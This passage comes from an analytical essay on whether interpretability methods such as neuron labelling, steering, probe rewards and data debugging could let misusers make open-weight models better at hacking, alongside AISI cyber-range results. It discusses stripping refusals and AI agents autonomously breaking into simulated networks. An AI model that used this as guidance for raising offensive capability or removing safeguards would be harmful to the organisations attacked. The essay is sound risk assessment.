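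A better method for removing refusals could still matter for a new model in the days before someone uploads a modified copy, or for a model whose safeguards resist the usual techniques.

### From simulated networks to real ones

Success on a range may greatly overstate what a model could do to a real organisation. AISI's ranges have no defenders to watch the network or respond when the model sets off an alarm. Both Doing Life ranges are guaranteed to have a way through, because AISI planted one. Faisal notes that the simulated companies also run everything on their own machines, whereas many real ones use cloud services. Martin quotes AISI's warning that neither range "necessarily shows a model could compromise a well-defended network".

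The objection is strong when the target is a bank with a full-time security team, but weaker for a small firm where nobody reads the alerts, because such a network may have plenty of weaknesses that no one planted. The new ranges also address some of the criticisms of The Last Ones. On them, Kimi K3.1 Pro worked around antivirus software and, on one occasion, broke in from outside without a password. But both Kimi and Mythos 5 failed on Zero Energy, which has no planted route.

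In some respects the tests could understate the danger. The models worked alone, whereas a criminal could step in when a model got stuck, or attack hundreds of companies and pursue only the attacks that worked. AISI also did not test exploit development in December, which had been one of Kimi K3's weak points in July. The range results would not show how much Kimi K3.1 Pro has improved at it, if at all.

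Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI described sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of cyber tests and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. This is some reason to doubt the most alarming forecasts. But GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so its launch is much weaker evidence about what would happen if anyone could download a model that good.

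In the autumn of 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, argued that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April, there would have been more cyber incidents, but the world would have been more or less fine. Lambert's evidence was GLM-5.3, which Lambert considered equally capable. Its weights had been public for more than a month, and little seemed to have changed. By contrast, the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states.

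A month is a short time to judge by, because criminals need time to build a new model into their methods, and victims may not discover a break-in for months, or may keep it quiet. Then, in October, a rush of critical security flaws was announced, including one in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. At the end of that month, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by the claim but admitted to being "nervous about it". Lambert was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a change that would force the whole industry to work with software differently, at considerable expense. Lambert also gave more credit to those in AI safety who had warned of a period of instability.

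October's events do not show how much open-weight models contributed. A rise in announced flaws shows that people are finding more flaws, and many of those people are trying to get them fixed. It does not show how many attackers found the same flaws, or whether those attackers used open-weight models, closed models or no models at all.

Lambert also describes an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox. The experiment involved real software, so it avoids some of the objections to simulated networks. Lambert finds the result reassuring because finding a browser flaw is only one stage of an attack, and the attacker still has to get victims to visit the website. AISI's December results make this less reassuring, because Kimi K3.1 Pro carried out all 23 steps of an attack without human help in three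 of its ten attempts on Doing Life, although nobody was defending the network.

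## How much today's tools can read and change

Refusals barely held back the best open-weight models in AISI's tests, so misusers are limited mainly by a lack of skill. To supply that skill through interpretability, someone would have to find the parts of a model that produce an ability and improve them without breaking anything else, at a price that people outside the large AI companies could afford. Several studies from the autumn of 2026 suggest that finding out what a model's parts do has become much easier, but there is less evidence on changing those parts.

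### The case that most neurons have one main job

For several years, most researchers thought that single neurons were a poor place to start. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic called the neuron the most natural unit of computation in a network but an unnatural one for people to understand. Some neurons respond to unrelated concepts, and the usual explanation, known as superposition, is that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons. If so, many different ways of grouping concepts into neurons would work almost equally well, and a researcher would learn almost nothing from finding that two concepts share one. This is why the field turned to sparse autoencoders.

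Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, had accepted this view and helped find some of the evidence for it. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread that evidence. The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

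Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A smaller version had one neuron for cars in general, where a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. The theory of superposition predicts instead that the smallest versions should mix unrelated things, because they have the least room.

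Neurons in language models can still respond to text that seems unrelated. One began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy" during training, and then also responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each trigger grew out of the one before, though they might seem arbitrary to someone who saw only the finished neuron.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The audits counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two results come from different models and standards, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the tools have improved.

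Cammarata warns against relying too heavily on the 90%. It depends on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it, and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which some people would call one job and others several. The labelling tool can also make a neuron look less specialised than it is. It marked some of the Titanic neuron's activity as unrelated because it used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

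AI agents can now label a model's neurons and run experiments to check whether the labels are right. Even Qwen3-8B, a relatively small model, has 442,368 neurons, and a person who spent five minutes on each would need about 18 working years to label them all.

### Measurements from Goodfire and Anthropic

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In this mixture-of-experts model, most neurons are divided into groups called experts, and only a few experts run on each token. When the researchers silenced the weakest 92.2% of activations in the running experts, the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. Most of these neurons' influence therefore seems to come from strong activations, which are the easiest to describe.

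Agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Using the description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Models could also use the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired.

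The 95% figure still allows many false flags if the goal is to find rare events. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of a hundred, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in either direction. Out of 10,000 passages, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so about five out of six flags would be false. The 73% is better evidence that the descriptions capture something real, because a label that merely sounded right would be unlikely to work as a substitute for the neuron. But more than a quarter of the repairable damage remained, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons mix unrelated roles.

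Anthropic published supporting evidence two weeks later. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes each neuron fire and what it contributes to a model's output. They interpreted those contributions with the J-lens, a tool introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) to show which concepts a model is about to put into words. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for questions about the Gospels, which seem unrelated. In both cases, though, it makes the model more likely to output "John", which is also the name of the fourth Gospel's author.

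Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a different measurement from Cammarata's 90%. The John neuron has one effect and at least two triggers, so it looks simple in a study of outputs but may not in a study of inputs. The effect matters more to someone who wants to change a model's behaviour.

Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of the neurons involved represented something related to that fact. The Barack Obama neuron that Yona and colleagues could use alone to disrupt a model's recall may therefore be an unusually easy case. Someone misusing a model could still read knowledge spread over many neurons, but would have to change more of them to alter it.

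### How much the labels leave out

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. *Media Monitor* reports that Hilton also thinks Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right. A list of what each neuron does doesn't show how the neurons work together, which may be most of the difficulty. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that two parts of a model can each be easy to interpret and have a strong connection between them, yet never act together on real text. Someone who read that connection off the weights would infer a mechanism that the model doesn't use. The neuron labels also leave out attention,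 the mechanism that moves information from one word to another. Dan Balsam of Goodfire expects attention to need a different tool.

Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Potts has defended the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. All three critics were responding to the essay, before the companion paper and Anthropic's study came out. The new measurements weaken the charge that it was only a hunch, but they provide little evidence about how the parts combine, so most of Hilton's objection still applies.

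Plausible explanations can also be wrong. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even tests of cause and effect can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and got readings that seemed to show a response to the people's emotions. Tigges and colleagues included random baselines to guard against this kind of error, but someone in a hurry to misuse a model might not.

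testingthewaters (2026) argues in the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that results like Goodfire's depend on the text researchers happen to test, whereas the field set out to predict how models behave in new situations. A label based on ordinary web pages may not describe what a neuron does during an attack on an unfamiliar network.

The most detailed check on Goodfire's numbers so far is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026). Goodfire's figure of 92.2% came from a single model, so the group tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. Larger models kept a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons overall. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model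 to 21.5% in the largest, while the total number of neurons in the model grew 36-fold.

| Family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

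Part of Goodfire's result also depends on which neurons it counted. The paper left untouched one expert that runs on every token. When that expert is counted, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. None of this tests whether the labels are accurate, which inneratom-ai plans to do next.

Even if every one of the 286,000 neurons had a perfect label, nobody could read through them all to find out why the largest Gemma 3 model chose a particular word. The model needs that many to keep its predictions almost unchanged on text of every kind, but controlling one narrow behaviour takes far fewer. Arora and colleagues used about 100 neurons to control how a model handled a grammar task. Hacking is a much broader ability than grammatical agreement. Planning an attack, writing code and reading error messages probably draw on many different parts of a model, so a misuser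 who hoped to improve them all would need to work with a number of neurons closer to 286,000 than to 100.

However, a misuser needs much less understanding than a safety researcher. To show that a model is safe, a researcher has to rule out dangerous behaviour anywhere in it, including in situations nobody has tested. A misuser needs only one change that works, and can test it on a practice network without knowing why it works. Hilton's 0.01% figure is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that interpretability will make AI safe than to doubt that it will help someone misuse AI.

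Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the best resourced in the field, is putting less effort into explaining models completely, which had long been its aim. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would concentrate on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons include urgent needs, such as finding out why models have misbehaved, so the change does not show that the team considers full understanding impossible.

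### From reading to changing

In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam compared a language model to an old computer program in which some modules communicate when they shouldn't and others don't when they should. Balsam said that interpretability researchers have become good at reading such a program, but that reorganising it remains an open problem.

Goodfire removed a language model's ability to use German while preserving its Dutch. The two languages share so much vocabulary and grammar that a crude edit would probably damage both. The researchers used parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into parts that do separate jobs, followed by targeted training. The result is evidence that closely related abilities can be separated. It is weaker evidence that an ability can be added, because deleting German only requires finding what is already there. Because the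 method included further training, it is also unclear how much interpretability contributed to the result.

Another Goodfire researcher corrected an error of judgement by adjusting a single neuron. Models tended to say that someone should drive everyone home after four drinks, because the others had had eight. The researcher found a neuron whose activation rose with the number of drinks, but not steeply enough. Amplifying it fixed the answer, and Goodfire saw no side effects. Of these examples, this comes closest to an improvement in skill. But the model already had a neuron that tracked the drinks, and the researcher had to know which answer was wrong before looking for the cause.

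Balsam called steering "cheating". Steering can prove that a mechanism matters, but it doesn't fix the fault that kept the neuron from firing correctly. Someone who steers a hacking model would have to find a setting that helps on every step of an attack, or keep changing the setting during the attack.

Steering too hard can also turn a model's output into gibberish, and Balsam offered a geometric explanation. Models seem to represent some concepts, such as the days of the week, as points around a circle. Steering usually moves the model's activity in a straight line, which from Monday to Friday cuts through the inside of the circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of 1, the line's midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre. This is far from every day, so it corresponds to activity that did not occur in training. Goodfire gets better results by following the curve.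 In a model of proteins, this let its researchers control how many blades a propeller-shaped protein had.

### What steering costs in general ability

An older experiment shows how much damage a crude intervention can do. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more unsafe requests. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the model's activity and amplified one feature linked to refusal, first moderately and then more strongly.

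| | Unaltered | Moderate steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The general knowledge test has four options per question, so strong steering left the model only 11 points above guessing. Extra refusals cannot explain the lower scores, because the model never refused a test question. By comparison, a written instruction to think about safety raised refusals of unsafe requests to only 69.5%, but it changed both test scores by no more than one point.

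These figures don't show how much damage steering must do today, because they come from one small model and one early autoencoder. Dombrowski and colleagues later found that another method derived from interpretability did less damage than fine-tuning, and Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in Part 2 of their study that single neurons steer about as well as trained methods. But a method can produce the intended behaviour and still do harm elsewhere, so a claim of no side effects is only as reliable as the tests behind it.

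Side effects would be especially damaging in a long attack. Suppose an attack has 23 steps, as on AISI's Doing Life range, and a model has the same chance of completing each step and can't retry. With a 95% chance per step, it would finish 31% of attacks. If steering lowered the chance to 90%, it would finish only 9%. Real models can retry, which reduces the effect, but a misuser would still have to check that an edit hadn't made the model less reliable. By the same arithmetic, a tool that raised the chance per step from 95% to 98% would double the success rate to 63%, but that would take far more than making a model forget German or fixing its answer to one question about drink-driving.

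### Who can use the tools

Much of the material needed to use these tools on open-weight models is free. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved J-lens in *Circuits Updates* and link to its code, a set of ready-made lenses and an online demonstration for Qwen3.6-27B. Arora and colleagues also published their code for tracing neurons.

The *Neuron Persona Library* shows that every neuron in a small model can be tested individually. It records how Qwen3-8B answers "Who are you?" when each of its 442,368 neurons is pushed up and then down, with the replies labelled by Claude Haiku 5.5. In about 4% of cases the model identified itself as someone or something other than an AI, including, once, a smallpox virus. Anyone can search or download the results, but they are of little use for misuse, because making a model call itself a virus doesn't give it any knowledge of virology. The labels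 are also rough. They are based on only one question, no human has checked them, and about a third of the replies to strong pushes change when the same test is run in a different batch.

The project probably needed little computing. It produced about 1.9 million replies of at most 160 tokens each, or at most roughly 300 million tokens in total. A chip generating 10,000 tokens a second would need a little over eight hours, not counting the labelling. Neurons come with the model, whereas a sparse autoencoder or the costly multi-layer tool that Barez and colleagues describe has to be trained separately first. Probes also need little computing, and Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that they were a "really boring technique" that worked.

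The largest models are harder to work with because just running one takes a cluster of chips. Cammarata nevertheless reports similar results for neurons in Kimi K3, and Goodfire has reproduced some of its other work at that scale. The $1,000 monthly fee for Goodfire's Silico service covers five to ten autonomous experiments a week, or roughly $23 to $46 per experiment. Balsam said that Goodfire was not making significant money on individual subscriptions, so the price may rise. Even at several times that price, an experiment would cost little compared with a large training run. But experiments can fail, and nobody has established how many it would take to improve a model's hacking.

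Agents are also starting to replace expertise. In *J-space, open models*, Elie, a self-described non-expert in the field, describes using Anthropic's model Fable to help design six interpretability experiments, run them almost autonomously and write up the results. Without the model, Elie would not have had the time to do them or even thought of them. But Elie had access to a cluster, spent time going over the results with the agent, and warned that the design might not make sense to an expert. Goodfire has its researchers write their judgement into Silico's instructions, and users say that this makes the biggest difference. So agents can already carry out standard experiments for a capable programmer, but an expert still seems to help in deciding which experiments are worth running and noticing when a result is an accident.

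Lack of expertise may hold back a misuser less than a scientist, since a misuser can use a cyber range or a set of hacking exercises to test whether an edit helped. A more practical obstacle is that the agents in these examples are closed models. Elie used Fable, the *Neuron Persona Library* used Claude Haiku, and Silico runs only on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with Goodfire's own guardrails on top. Someone who asked one of these agents to make a model better at attacking companies would risk a refusal or a ban. They could use an open-weight agent instead, but it would be less capable at research. If the four-to-seven-month gap that AISI measured in hacking also holds for research, open-weight agents should be able to do by mid-2027 what these closed ones did in 2026.

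## Whether interpretability can make a model more skilled

Experiments on a model's internal workings are getting cheap, but this helps a would-be hacker only if some of them make the model better at hacking for less money than ordinary training. Researchers have tried to improve models by controlling what they learn from training data, using their internal signals as rewards, and steering them to use abilities they rarely show. They have tested these methods mostly on harmless tasks, such as school mathematics and factual accuracy. The implications for hacking depend largely on whether a model already has the skill but rarely shows it, or lacks it.

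### Eliciting a skill and teaching one

Eliciting an ability that a model already has can raise a test score as much as teaching it a new one, so researchers have to look at how the score rose. Suppose a language model plays chess badly until someone alters it. If the unaltered model found the winning move in one of every 50 tries, the alteration probably elicited the skill. If it never found the move in a million tries, and began to find it only after training on a large collection of games, it learned something new. The size of the alteration is another clue. A dozen adjustments that nudge a model towards checking its work can't contain a library of chess openings, so if they are enough to make it play openings well, the openings were already in the weights.

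Developers often improve a finished model's skills with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the standard formula for the ideal result:

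*p*₁(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) / *β*)

Here *p*₀(*y*) is the probability that the original model gives answer *y*, *p*₁(*y*) is the probability after training, *r*(*y*) is the reward for that answer, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The formula multiplies probabilities the model already had. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *β* is 0.2. The odds of a correct answer then rise about 148-fold. A model that originally had a 1% chance of answering correctly ends up with a 60% chance, and one that had a one-in-a-million chance ends up with about one in 6,700.

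A weaker penalty would raise both figures, but training can still only reinforce successes that occur, and a one-in-a-million success takes a million attempts on average. Bhalla and colleagues note that if a model is too unlikely to show a behaviour, this kind of training almost certainly can't instil it without damaging other abilities. To plant unusual habits in a model for an experiment, they first trained it on written examples of those habits.

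The formula also leaves out the fact that real training proceeds in stages. A model that masters easy chess puzzles may begin to solve slightly harder ones, and eventually puzzles it had almost no chance of solving at the start. Reinforcement learning may therefore teach a model new skills as well as elicit those it already has. This fits the mathematical analysis in *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects*, which concludes that reinforcement learning improves steadily with more data as long as the tasks are not too difficult for the model.

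Researchers disagree about how much of this later training is elicitation. Dan Balsam of Goodfire told The Cognitive Revolution it is "directionally true" that most of a model's knowledge and ability comes from its original training, and that later training mostly makes unlikely behaviour more likely. He conceded that this may not hold for the newest models, which go through very heavy reinforcement learning. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* also describes later training as elicitation, but rejects the stronger claim that it mostly teaches style and needs only a few thousand examples. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) still lists what reinforcement learning does to a model as an open question.

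If interpretability can only elicit skills a model already has, a misuser can get no more from it than the developer's training left in the weights. That might still be a lot in a model trained on most of the internet and a great deal of code.

### What ordinary fine-tuning achieved

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the usual benchmark for what a well-funded attacker could do to an open-weight model without interpretability. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then acted as that attacker, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods.

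Wallace and colleagues first trained the model to stop refusing, which reduced its general ability little or not at all. In biology, the tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's open-weight R1-0528 with web browsing. The researchers attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and to better use of web browsing. The model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, despite being trained specifically for this.

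The cyber training helped even less. After practising on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, the model did slightly better on professional-level ones, but the difference was within the margin of error. Neither it nor o3 completed any of five cyber ranges without hints. gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tests, so removing refusals could not help, and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, made mistakes with its tools or gave up on promising ideas too soon, problems that had little to do with security. Wallace and colleagues also tried other methods, including training on successful solutions from a stronger model, but none added more than four percentage points.

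OpenAI decided to publish the weights partly because the gains over other open-weight models were small. Even those gains may be overstated, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the other models the same training. But the team also had little training data and used simple tools, so an attacker with more data or better tools might have got further.

The study is now more useful for its method than as a guide to current risk. Fifteen months after the release of gpt-oss, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which completed some of AISI's simulated attacks without extra training. Those tests don't show how much a million dollars of specialised training would add. It could add more than it did to gpt-oss, because a model that can already carry out a long plan might make better use of security knowledge. It could add less if Moonshot has already given the model similar training.

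An interpretability tool that improved only gpt-oss's knowledge of hacking would probably have changed little, because knowledge was not the model's main problem. Better time management and persistence would have helped, but these are useful in almost every job people give to AI agents, so AI companies are already spending heavily on improving them. To make a difference, an interpretability tool would have to find something in a downloaded model that this work had missed.

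### Choosing what a model learns

Models often learn more from training data than anyone intended. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from February 2026, gives the example of a text that works through basic mathematics in the voice of a pirate. A model that trains on many such texts gets better at mathematics but also starts to talk like a pirate all the time. Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to split the change that one such text would make to a model into labelled parts, including some for pirate talk. Its approach, which it calls "intentional design", aims to choose among those parts so that the model learns the mathematics without the pirate talk.

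Goodfire hopes this will eventually let models learn from far fewer examples. An ordinary reward is a single number, which indicates that an answer was bad but not why. A human expert could explain the mistake in a sentence, and interpretability tools might translate that sentence into a change to the relevant part of the model. This would matter for misuse because suitable training examples can be harder to get than computing power.

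So far, though, this is mostly a plan. Goodfire admits that the pirate problem has easier solutions, such as rewriting the same mathematics in ordinary English. Blocking the part of the update that concerns pirates fails, because the model learns to produce pirate talk another way. Some algorithms avoid this, but Goodfire's current techniques can shape only relatively simple behaviours. The host of The Cognitive Revolution, who interviewed Balsam and Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, in *Don't Fight Backprop*, reported that both accepted that the techniques were immature and that developers probably shouldn't use them on frontier models yet.

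The most developed piece of this programme is predictive data debugging, which forecasts what a model will learn from a dataset before training. Bhalla and colleagues tested it mainly on Dolci, a public collection of about 260,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better. Training on these pairs makes a model favour answers like those marked as better. The researchers ran the pairs through Llama 3.1 8B and used a sparse autoencoder to see which features were more active in the better answers. They predicted that training would strengthen those features, then trained the model to test this.

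The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much different groups of features changed (*R*² = 0.9). Predictions of how the model would respond to particular kinds of question were less accurate, at 58%. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a single kind of question often makes up only about 0.1% of the data, or about 260 pairs.

The method found several problems that few people would have thought to test for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that training on Dolci made the model flatter people who asked nonsensical but profound-sounding questions about physics. The training also made the model invent web links when people asked for help with sensitive subjects. As a check, the researchers planted references to goblins in some of the data. The trained model brought up goblins in about half its answers, and the method identified the cause.

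Bhalla and colleagues found problems more easily than they fixed them. Training on Dolci had also made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The researchers largely corrected this in models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights by subtracting a feature's score from the reward, and the models kept much of the intended improvement in general ability. But when they tried to correct four habits that appeared only with particular kinds of question, the improvement was statistically significant for only one, the invented links. For general flattery, a stronger correction lowered the model's accuracy without making it much less flattering, apparently because the data contained too little information about that habit.

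Compared with ordinary training on the same data, the method produced fewer bad habits at about the same level of ability. The researchers did not show that it makes a model more capable than ordinary training does. Their test closest to a dangerous domain was the one on harmful requests, which measures willingness to comply rather than ability. They also do not report the total cost. Ai2 (2026), the non-profit that published Dolci, points out that the work required the training data, intermediate versions of the model and the training recipe as well as the weights. Tracing a fault in an open-weight model would therefore be hard if its developer published only the weights, but someone checking their own training data already has that data. Balsam said that Goodfire had repeated the results on models as large as Kimi K3.

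A misuser might still save money if forecasts helped them avoid failed training runs. Hypothetically, if each run cost $20,000 and a forecast cut the attempts from five to two, the saving would be $60,000. The forecasts may get cheaper too. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) summarise a dataset as an average pattern of internal activity, add that pattern to a model while it runs, and look for changes in its behaviour, without training it. But they designed this method to reveal unintended biases and safety risks. It is probably much easier to forecast that a model will become biased or flattering than that it will get better at a long task with many steps.

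Choosing a small set of good examples could be more valuable. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* concludes that a model learning by imitation does best with a few carefully chosen, challenging examples, and that too many can weaken what it learned earlier. A tool that picked those examples out of a large collection could therefore improve skill as well as save money. In a related experiment on unwanted behaviour, Goodfire used probes and other methods to rank pairs of answers by how much they were likely to contribute to a harmful habit, then removed the top 30,000 or swapped their labels, and retrained the model. An equivalent experiment for skill would have to show that the selected examples produced a better model than the same number chosen by an ordinary method, such as asking another model to pick them.

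### Using internal signals as rewards

Reinforcement learning is expensive when the answers are hard to check. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, from making false claims in long answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, could check each claim by searching the web, but using it throughout training would have been expensive. The researchers therefore had Gemini check a sample of claims and trained probes to predict its verdicts from Gemma's internal activity.

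The probes first flagged claims that were probably false. Gemma then kept, withdrew or corrected each one, and other probes scored the result. This score was the main part of the reward. A model trained against a probe may learn to get better scores without improving, so the researchers ran the scoring probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which training could not change.

The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but only part of this reduction came from training. Much of it came from catching errors as Gemma wrote. The probes kept running, and for each suspicious claim the system had Gemma generate 32 possible corrections and inserted the best one into the answer. Without this help, the trained model made 10% fewer false claims than the original. The original model made roughly 30% fewer when it had the same kind of monitoring and corrections but no new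 training.

Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards over the first 300 training steps, and estimated that using Gemini instead would have cost about $344,064, or 90 times as much. These figures exclude the rest of the training and the labels that Gemini had to provide first. The model became somewhat more accurate in long answers, but there was no sign that it had become more capable in general. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and nine other scores moved by one point or less.

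One result suggests that interpretability can bring out hidden ability. The researchers had Gemma write up to 256 corrections for each false claim, then chose the best one either by using the probes or by asking Gemma to grade its own corrections from 1 to 10. With all 256 corrections to choose from, the probes' choices were right nearly 15 percentage points more often than the choices based on Gemma's grades. Gemma's internal activity evidently contained information about the quality of the corrections that its written grades did not reflect.

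How much a cheaper reward would help someone train a model for hacking depends on how much of the training cost goes on checking answers. If checking accounts for 80% of the cost, making it 90 times cheaper saves about 79% of the total, but if it accounts for 1%, the saving is slightly less than 1%. Checking is cheap in a capture-the-flag exercise, because a simple program can check whether the model has retrieved the hidden text. Checking advice in biology is likely to cost more, because it may take an expert or a laboratory. But the probes would first need reliable labels to learn from, which an attacker without expertise would struggle to provide. Prasad and colleagues tested only factual accuracy, so their results don't show whether a probe could identify good work in either field.

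An internal signal might be more useful in long tasks, even when the final result is easy to check. A chess player learns who won only at the end of the game, but a good estimate of who is ahead at move 20 makes it easier to learn which moves were mistakes. If a model's internal activity contained a similar estimate of how well a task was going, a probe could use it to provide rewards during the task as well as at the end.

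### Steering a base model into reasoning

The best evidence that steering can bring out hidden skill comes from mathematics. A base model has been through only its original training. Developers can turn it into a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, by using reinforcement learning or training it to imitate a stronger reasoning model. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the resulting improvement they could reproduce by steering the base model.

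They started by recording a reasoning model's activity as it solved problems. A very small sparse autoencoder sorted its sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking an earlier result or going back to try another approach. For each category, they found a pattern that made the base model behave in the same way when they added it to the model's activity. Then they ran the base model and the reasoning model together. The base model wrote the answer, but wherever the two disagreed about the next word, the reasoning model's activity determined which pattern to add. The share of the gap that steering closed is

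gap closed = (steered score − base score) ÷ (reasoning score − base score)

They tested nine pairs of models on three sets of mathematics problems. For the four pairs whose reasoning model had learned by reinforcement, steering closed about 76% of the gap on average. For models that had learned by imitation, it closed only about 11%, though that figure seems to include one model trained both ways. Some of the results for school mathematics (GSM8K) and a harder set of problems (MATH500) follow.

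| Model size and training | Test | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, reinforcement | MATH500 | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| 7 billion, reinforcement | MATH500 | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| 32 billion, reinforcement | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| 32 billion, reinforcement | MATH500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
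| 32 billion, imitation | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| 32 billion, imitation | MATH500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

The 76% average slightly overstates how well steering works. On the harder problems, steering closed 95% of the gap for the smallest model, but that gap was only about nine percentage points. It closed only 50% to 60% of much bigger gaps for the two larger reinforcement-trained models on the same test. Steering may therefore work less well where it would matter most, with large models and hard problems. Still, a rise from 61.1% to 81.8% is a big improvement for a method that doesn't change the weights and alters the model's activity on only about 12% of tokens.

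Venhoff and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance to the model would produce the improvement. Steering with random patterns of the same strength made the model perform worse than no steering, and choosing at random among the real patterns closed only 20–28% of the gap. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning methods it already has, whereas imitation also teaches new ones. They acknowledge that imitation might only look different because their steering patterns failed to capture what the imitation-trained models had learned.

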